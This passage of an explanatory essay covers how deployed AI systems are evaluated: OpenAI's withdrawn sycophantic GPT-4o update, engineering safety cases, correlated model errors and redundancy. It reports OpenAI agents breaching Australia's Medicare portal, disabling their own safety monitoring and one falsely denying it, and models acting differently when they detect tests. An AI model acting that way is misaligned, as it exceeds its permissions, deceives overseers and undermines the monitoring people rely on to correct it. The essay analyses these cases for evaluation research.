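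This study measured patient outcomes, which matter more than an AUC. However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to be monitored, so something else that changed in the same months could account for part of the improvement. The study also evaluated the whole monitoring system, including how nurses responded to the alarms, so a hospital with the same network but fewer nurses might see no benefit.

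### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT for most users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong with a model update. The update had done well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared requests before release. OpenAI had also given it to a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements and released the update.

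None of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy directly. The user trial could not make up for this, because people often like agreement. OpenAI had also trained the update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the influence of the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Both the training and the trial therefore favoured answers that pleased people, so a larger trial with the same measurements would probably have given the same wrong result with more confidence.

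Each of several changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have caused the problem. The company also said it had not fully recognised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The distribution of requests had shifted since OpenAI designed its tests. Sycophancy does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone asking for a recipe.

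OpenAI learned that it lacked a test for sycophancy only after people complained about real conversations. It responded by adding such tests and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. These changes should catch a similar fault next time.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent's mistakes can take effect immediately because it can send messages, change files and use other computer systems, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

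In June, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

OpenAI disclosed two more cases on 20 October, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, an agent treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

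These accounts are valuable because they describe failures during real work, and few companies have published as much about failures of their own systems. But we cannot calculate a failure rate from 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and what share of their failures OpenAI noticed. A rising count could mean worse agents, more use or better monitoring. The October cases add a problem that car crash records do not have, because an agent that weakens its monitoring also makes the record less complete.

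### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the weak connection between test results before release and what happens afterwards. Tests may be out of date, or the model may have seen the questions in training. Tests also tend to leave out the long, untidy tasks people bring to a model. The experts add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

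*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and conversations drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, separated the two with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now old, and OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested than for its predecessor.

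A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, examined whether recognition affects covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Extra training reduced these from 13% to 0.4% of cases for OpenAI's o3 model. But the models sometimes reasoned that they were in a test, and further experiments indicated that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the reduction may therefore be due to better recognition of tests.

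Suppose, for example, that a model breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, the testers will see it break the rule in 0.2% of them. If it also misclassifies 10% of real tasks as tests, it will break the rule in 1.8% of real tasks, nine times the rate the testers saw.

More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. The rule of three and similar calculations assume that a model is as likely to fail on a given task in a test as in use. This is normally reasonable because the weights are identical, but a test request may contain small clues that a real one lacks, and the model responds to the whole input. The test inputs then, in effect, come from a different distribution, even if their subject matter matches real use perfectly.

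Testers can reduce the clues by replaying real requests or by letting an agent work in a copy of a company's systems. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Neither method can rule out remaining clues, and for the most dangerous tasks a fully realistic test may itself be unsafe. Records of real use avoid the problem of clues, at least where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

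### Gradual release

Most uses of these systems go well enough that people come back. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Continued use does not prove that the answers were correct, but a model that often failed badly at common tasks would have trouble keeping so many users.

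Developers can use this volume for testing by releasing a new version to a small share of users, watching for problems and then expanding the release. Suppose a fault affects one message in a million. A test set of 10,000 typical requests has about a 1% chance of revealing it. If 1% of those 18 billion messages went to the new version, the fault would occur about 180 times in a week, including in situations that testers might not have thought to set up. Waymo also expands in stages, starting on closed courses and then testing on public roads.

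Relying on records of use works only if someone notices the failures and can undo the change in time. OpenAI's small user trial did not expose GPT-4o's sycophancy, although the fault was common enough for people to complain within days of the full release. A wrong legal citation may go unnoticed until it reaches a court. A user may give a thumbs up to a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged their delusion.

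Gradual release also depends on early failures being tolerable. A company loses little by withdrawing a chatbot that flatters its users, but withdrawing a model does not help once someone has obtained workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Releasing the model to 1% of users makes such an answer less likely in the first week, but if the model does give one, the trial has caused the harm it was meant to prevent.

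A long record without failures does not prove that a model is robust either. By the rule of three, 18 billion messages without a disastrous answer would still be compatible with about three in the next 18 billion. That limit assumes that neither the attackers' methods nor the model changes, but OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year before the update it withdrew.

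## Engineering safety arguments for systems with learned parts

Engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts. An airliner can keep flying after one engine fails, and a driverless car could misread a road sign without hurting anyone if another part catches the mistake. On this view, developers need assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the whole system will behave acceptably in use. They do not have to prove that the model is robust.

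*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a National Academies committee, sets out this approach in detail. The committee compares 97% accuracy on ImageNet with a common requirement for safety-critical systems of at most one error in a billion. Meeting that requirement would mean cutting the error rate by a factor of 30 million, and the committee does not expect existing machine learning methods to achieve this alone.

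The comparison is rough. The 97% is the share of images for which a 2019 network had the right label among its five best guesses. Aviation engineers also usually state their requirement per hour of operation, and one misread image does not necessarily cause an accident. The committee's evidence stops at the end of 2024, and models have improved since. But the gap is so wide that better training alone is unlikely to close it.

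The committee also found that learned components fall short because their statistical assumptions give little weight to rare events. Suppose 99% of a car's training scenes are in dry weather and 1% are in snow. Cutting the error in dry weather from 2% to 1% lowers the average error by about one percentage point. Training would favour this change even if it made the model fail on half of the snowy scenes it used to get right, because those failures would add at most half a point. Developers can instead divide the car's work into scenarios, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing, and set a separate error limit for each based on the harm a mistake could cause.

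The committee suggests handling the remaining errors by restricting where a system operates, detecting unfamiliar inputs, acting only when the model's uncertainty is low, and adding independent safeguards.

### Restricting the operational domain

A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which its developers allow it to work. If a car is allowed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather, its developers don't need evidence about how it handles snow.

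The car must then recognise when those conditions no longer hold. It can use satellite positioning to identify which road it is on, but to detect fog it needs a camera and probably another learned model. As the National Academies point out, that model will make mistakes too. Suppose fog appears on one trip in 100 and the detector misses it 5% of the time. On one trip in 2,000, the car would then drive through fog with a vision model that nobody has tested in fog. A more sensitive detector would lower that figure but stop the car more often in clear weather.

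Unexpected situations also occur within the permitted conditions. The flooded road and closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's recalls were on routes its taxis were allowed to use. Restricting the conditions works best where the operator controls what can enter, as in a fenced-off part of a warehouse.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector compares a new input with the training data, usually by looking at the network's internal activity. If the activity is unlike anything seen in training, the detector raises an alarm, and the system can slow down or hand control to a person.

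A detector that looks for unfamiliar activity in a network can catch an unfamiliar object only if the object produces such activity. The National Academies describe deep networks as "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. If a network has learned to tell cars from lorries by size alone, a fallen tree as big as a car could produce much the same activity as a car, and the detector would not flag it. Training on more varied data makes this less likely, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter.

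Developers also have trouble measuring how well such a detector works. Once they have collected examples of an unfamiliar object, they will usually want to train the model on them, which makes the object familiar. They can keep some kinds of object out of training and count how many of those objects the detector catches. That result predicts performance in use only if the objects they held back resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter, and the committee acknowledges that nobody can check this beforehand.

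### Acting only when uncertainty is low

If a car's vision model cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and the model can try again at closer range. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 99% confidence are correct about 99% of the time.

Conformal prediction, one of the methods that the National Academies discuss, replaces a single answer with a set of labels. The set has a guaranteed chance of including the right label, and the developer can choose that chance, such as 99%.

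1. Collect 999 labelled images that the model did not train on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 990th as a threshold.
3. For a new image, score every possible label in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, which would put the label in the set. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will produce larger sets. A car that gets the answer "pedestrian or lamp post" can brake as it would for a pedestrian.

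However, 99% is an average over all images. Suppose 2% of the images are from night driving, and the prediction set leaves out the right label for 0.5% of daytime images and 25.5% of night images. The overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 25.5%, or 1%, so the guarantee holds even though the method leaves out the right label for about a quarter of night images. If half of winter driving is at night, the overall error rate rises to 13% in winter.

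Developers can calibrate a model separately for day and night if they have thought of the distinction and have enough examples of each. Sometimes they can also recalibrate it while the system is running. For example, a car can compare its prediction of a cyclist's path with the path the cyclist takes over the next few seconds.

The guarantee does not hold specifically for the cases in which the system acts. Suppose the overall error rate is 1% and half of the images get a single label. If all the errors are among those images, 2% of the confident answers are wrong. Very low error rates are also impractical to guarantee. A guarantee of one error in a billion takes about a billion calibration examples, because with fewer the method has to list every label. Ordinary testing faces much the same obstacle under the rule of three.

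### The arithmetic of redundancy

Independent safeguards can in principle reach a level of reliability that no single model can. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss only one pedestrian in a million.

Now suppose that a share β of each detector's misses has a cause that defeats both, such as glare. If p is the miss rate of each detector, the probability that both miss is

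βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.01, this is 0.00001 + 0.00000098, or about 11 in a million. The table extends the calculation to a third detector, assuming the shared cause makes all three fail.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two detectors both miss, per million | Three detectors all miss, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

Even if 1% of misses have a shared cause, a pair of detectors is about 90 times less likely to miss a pedestrian than a single detector. A third detector adds almost nothing because it does not help with the shared cause. To show directly that the pair misses together no more than once in a million, testers would need to observe about three million pedestrians without a joint miss.

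### How often do different sensors miss the same object?

Many driverless cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. The column for independent misses lists the product of the two miss rates.

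| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The miss rates are high partly because many of the objects are distant or partially hidden. The rates are also measured at single moments, while a moving car gets many chances to see the same object, so they do not show how often a car would miss an object entirely.

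At every distance, the two detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their misses were independent, and within 10 metres they did so nearly twice as often. Multiplying their average miss rates would therefore overestimate the protection from using both. Adding the camera still reduced the share of objects missed over all distances from 39.8% with lidar alone to 31.2%. The benefit varied by object, and 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

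### Can models trained on similar data fail independently?

Models that use the same kind of input have even more in common. The evidence on language models comes mostly from older models, but it consistently shows that they share errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two collections of test questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection and 60% on the other, at least about double the baseline rate. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, a pattern that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because good models would tend to agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

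*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

Shared errors limit the value of a majority vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the 15 included weaker models.

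Redundancy can still help when versions share errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people write 27 versions of one program, but used AI coding agents instead of people. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 versions passed an initial screening. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

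Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three versions vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been less than one failure per group. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single version. Voting gave no protection when two of the three versions shared a fault.

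Building a safeguard on a different model from the system it checks can reduce the overlap in their failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured an association of 0.92 between the failures of two agents built on the same model, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (they always fail together). Switching one agent to a different model lowered the association in all six comparisons. A safeguard that works on another principle, such as a switch that stops a robot when someone opens its cage, should share even fewer causes of failure with the model.

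### Linking evidence to a claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence and reasoning for each. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of the method.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through one step of such an argument, deriving a limit on a network's errors from a limit on system failures. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. An earlier safety assessment allowed it to miss at most two signs in 10,000. A camera takes 12 images during each approach, a network checks each image for the sign, and the system warns the pilots if the network detects the sign in at least six images.

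The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is

C(12, 7) p⁷(1 − p)⁵ + C(12, 8) p⁸(1 − p)⁴ + … + p¹²

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000. The limit of two in 10,000 allows p to be as high as 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that is wrong on a tenth of the images can thus be part of a system that meets a limit 500 times stricter.

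The calculation depends on the images being independent, but Pai acknowledges that successive pictures of the same sign are not. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. This adds about 0.1 percentage points to the network's error per image, but the system misses at least ten signs in 10,000, five times the limit. In the extreme case, a network could meet the 10% requirement by recognising 90% of signs every time and never recognising the rest.

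Pai replies that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which testers must check using realistic sequences of images. They would have to test the system's limit directly, as well as the error per image. By the rule of three, testing the system's limit takes about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign, which is demanding but possible.

It is possible partly because the limit is lenient. The pilot is still expected to see the sign, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure. A safety case for the system might include the following claims.

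| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots seldom overlook a No Entry sign | Records of taxiing aircraft | Pilots stay as attentive once they have a warning system, and fog does not hide the sign from both pilot and camera |
| The system misses at most two signs in 10,000 | Recorded approaches to signs | The recordings resemble the signs, airports and weather that the system will meet |
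| The network misses the sign in at most 10% of images | A labelled test set | The test images are representative, and misses do not cluster on particular signs |

The table lets readers challenge these assumptions but doesn't show that they are true. Pai also leaves false alarms and robustness to later work. The proposal for robustness is to count abnormal inputs as part of the operational domain and include them in the permitted error rate. This suits dirt on a lens, whose frequency engineers can estimate, better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds a weakness can use it as often as they like.

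### Operating conditions as a probability distribution

A safety case needs test inputs that reflect the conditions of use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates why with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the true accuracy there is 90.7%.

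Wiesbrock proposes describing the whole operational domain as a set of categories with probabilities. For a driverless train, these include line type, curves, signals and weather. The engineer states how common each value is and how the categories depend on one another. For example, snow falls only when it is cold, and high-speed lines have gentler curves. A program combines these statements into a distribution and draws test cases from it. Testers can also reweight the results of existing tests to match the distribution.

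With a written distribution, customers, developers and regulators can dispute specific assumptions, and testers can calculate how many tests they need. Limits for subgroups also become easier to set. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on the tracks. It misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock would require the system to meet the limit for each group.

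The method assumes that the failure rate is about the same throughout each category. Engineers are supposed to keep dividing categories until this is true, but Wiesbrock admits that they can hardly do so systematically. The category "snow", for example, might contain both light snow, in which the system works, and snow that covers the signals, in which it fails. If snow-covered signals are more common in use than in the test images, the estimate will be too optimistic.

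The probabilities may also be wrong, especially for rare conditions. If low sun shines into the camera more often than the engineers assumed, the tests will underestimate the failures it causes. Wiesbrock argues from earlier experiments that even a rough distribution is better than none. The new method has not yet had an in-depth trial on a real system.

### Assistants without a narrow domain

The National Academies concentrated on physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids. Their remedies are harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, whose operational domain is almost anything people type.

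Nobody can list the scenarios an assistant will face and their probabilities with much confidence, and the probabilities change as people find new uses for it. A novelty detector is of limited help because almost every long request is new in some way, and most new requests are harmless. Basic conformal prediction needs a list of possible answers, which doesn't exist for a task like writing a letter to a landlord. Developers could calibrate an assistant against a judge that marks whole answers as acceptable or not, but the guarantee would then cover only whether the judge marks an answer as acceptable.

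An assistant also lacks a fallback as dependable as slowing down. It can refuse to answer, but refusing may harm a user who is describing the symptoms of a heart attack.

Developers often add a second model to screen requests and answers. If it resembles the first, both may fail on the same inputs, and an attacker can search for requests that get past both. How often both fail on ordinary requests would then be a poor guide to how often they fail under attack. A monitor also lacks independence if the agent it watches can disable or weaken it, as two of OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's monitoring.

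Supporters of the engineering approach can reply that developers should restrict what an assistant can do instead of what people can ask it. A bank could let an assistant prepare payments but have ordinary software block any payment above $100 until a person approves it. Like a rule about which files an agent can change, this limit would hold whatever the model does. But no such limit protects a user who follows bad medical advice, because the harm comes from the answer itself.
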